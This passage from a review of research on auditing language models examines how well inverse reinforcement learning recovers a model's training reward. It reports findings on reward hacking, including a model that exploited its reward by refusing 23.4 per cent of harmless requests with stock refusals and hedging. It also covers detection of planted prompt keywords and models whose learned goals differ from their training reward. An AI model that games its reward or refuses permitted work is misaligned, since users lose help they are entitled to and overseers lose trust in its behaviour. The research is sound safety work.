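For the smaller model, retraining on a good recovered reward worked as well as the original training. The larger model's original training had barely reduced toxicity, so matching it proves little. The poor rewards came from language models whose original training had gone badly. For the smaller model, such a reward classified sentences no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect failed training, but a failed inference could produce the same score.

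The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels for toxicity, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the training reward did, so they differed from it. Selecting toxic and non-toxic examples in advance also strongly steered the method towards a reward based on toxicity.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured both things. Their method gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. It can find these pairs from the reward's own scores, or with the help of toxicity labels. The middle column below shows how often each version ranks a non-toxic text above a toxic one, and the last column is its distance from the training reward, ignoring scale and constants:

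| Version | Correct rankings | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on difficult pairs, found with labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on difficult pairs, found from scores | 92.2% | 0.822 |

The best classifier is the farthest from the reward that trained the model. The paper's text says this version has the smallest distance, but its table contradicts that. Someone building a toxicity filter would choose the version in the table's last row, but an auditor should prefer the one above it. In a retraining test on another small model, the new method reduced toxicity to 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the standard method and 4 per cent for the true training reward.

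### When the ambiguity has consequences

Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified text about equally well but scored it very differently. Some punished toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. This variety is a source of error for an audit, because one particular reward had trained the model. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless regard it as a strength, since it may reflect the range of human preferences.

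*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and updates a distribution over rewards over five rounds of data. For toxicity, the recovered reward was higher for the trained model's response than for the original model's in 75 per cent of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness, it was higher in 73 per cent of pairs with both.

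The remaining uncertainty about the reward affected retraining. After one round of data, a model trained on the average reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, retraining produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. A reward can rank ordinary responses well and still give high scores to strange ones, and training will push the model towards those strange responses.

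Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of their distribution over possible rewards as progress towards identifying the reward. More data should narrow it, but dividing the same data into rounds adds no information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same result either way. The distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features. If the training reward is not such a sum, the distribution can narrow tightly around a wrong one.

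Uncertainty about the recovered reward can give a useful warning. When researchers planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, this uncertainty distinguished the affected responses from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58.

### Looking for exploited features

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on more varied training rewards. They trained separate copies of Llama-2-7B on five known reward models. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained model with four from the original model, then fitted a reward that picks out the trained model's response. Z(x) cancels in this calculation, so they didn't have to compute it.

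The recovered rewards agreed with the known ones on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. Each was a network of 98 million parameters, about one-seventieth the size of the language model. Networks half that size did worse, but doubling the size brought no improvement. The small network represents only what training changed, so an auditor still needs the original model to predict any text.

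The researchers retrained the original model on a recovered reward. GPT-4 chose the retrained model's responses over those of the first trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. A method that trains directly on the same pairs, without a separate reward, came slightly closer to 50 per cent, so the reason to recover a reward here is to inspect it.

Beigi and colleagues split each reward into a sum of many features and looked for ones that were unusually active in responses known to exploit the training reward. In a model that refused too many requests, these features included stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Retraining with a penalty on them cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

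This goes beyond fitting a reward to behaviour, because the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour moved in the expected direction. But a penalty on refusal phrases might reduce refusals whatever the model's own objective was. The search also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must notice the problem before the search can begin.

All four audits compare the recovered reward with a known training reward or with labels for the same task. If the recovered reward doesn't match, the inference may be wrong, or the language model may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. To tell which, auditors would need a model whose goal is known and differs from its training reward. The largest model in these audits has 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues call for tests on models with more than 70 billion.
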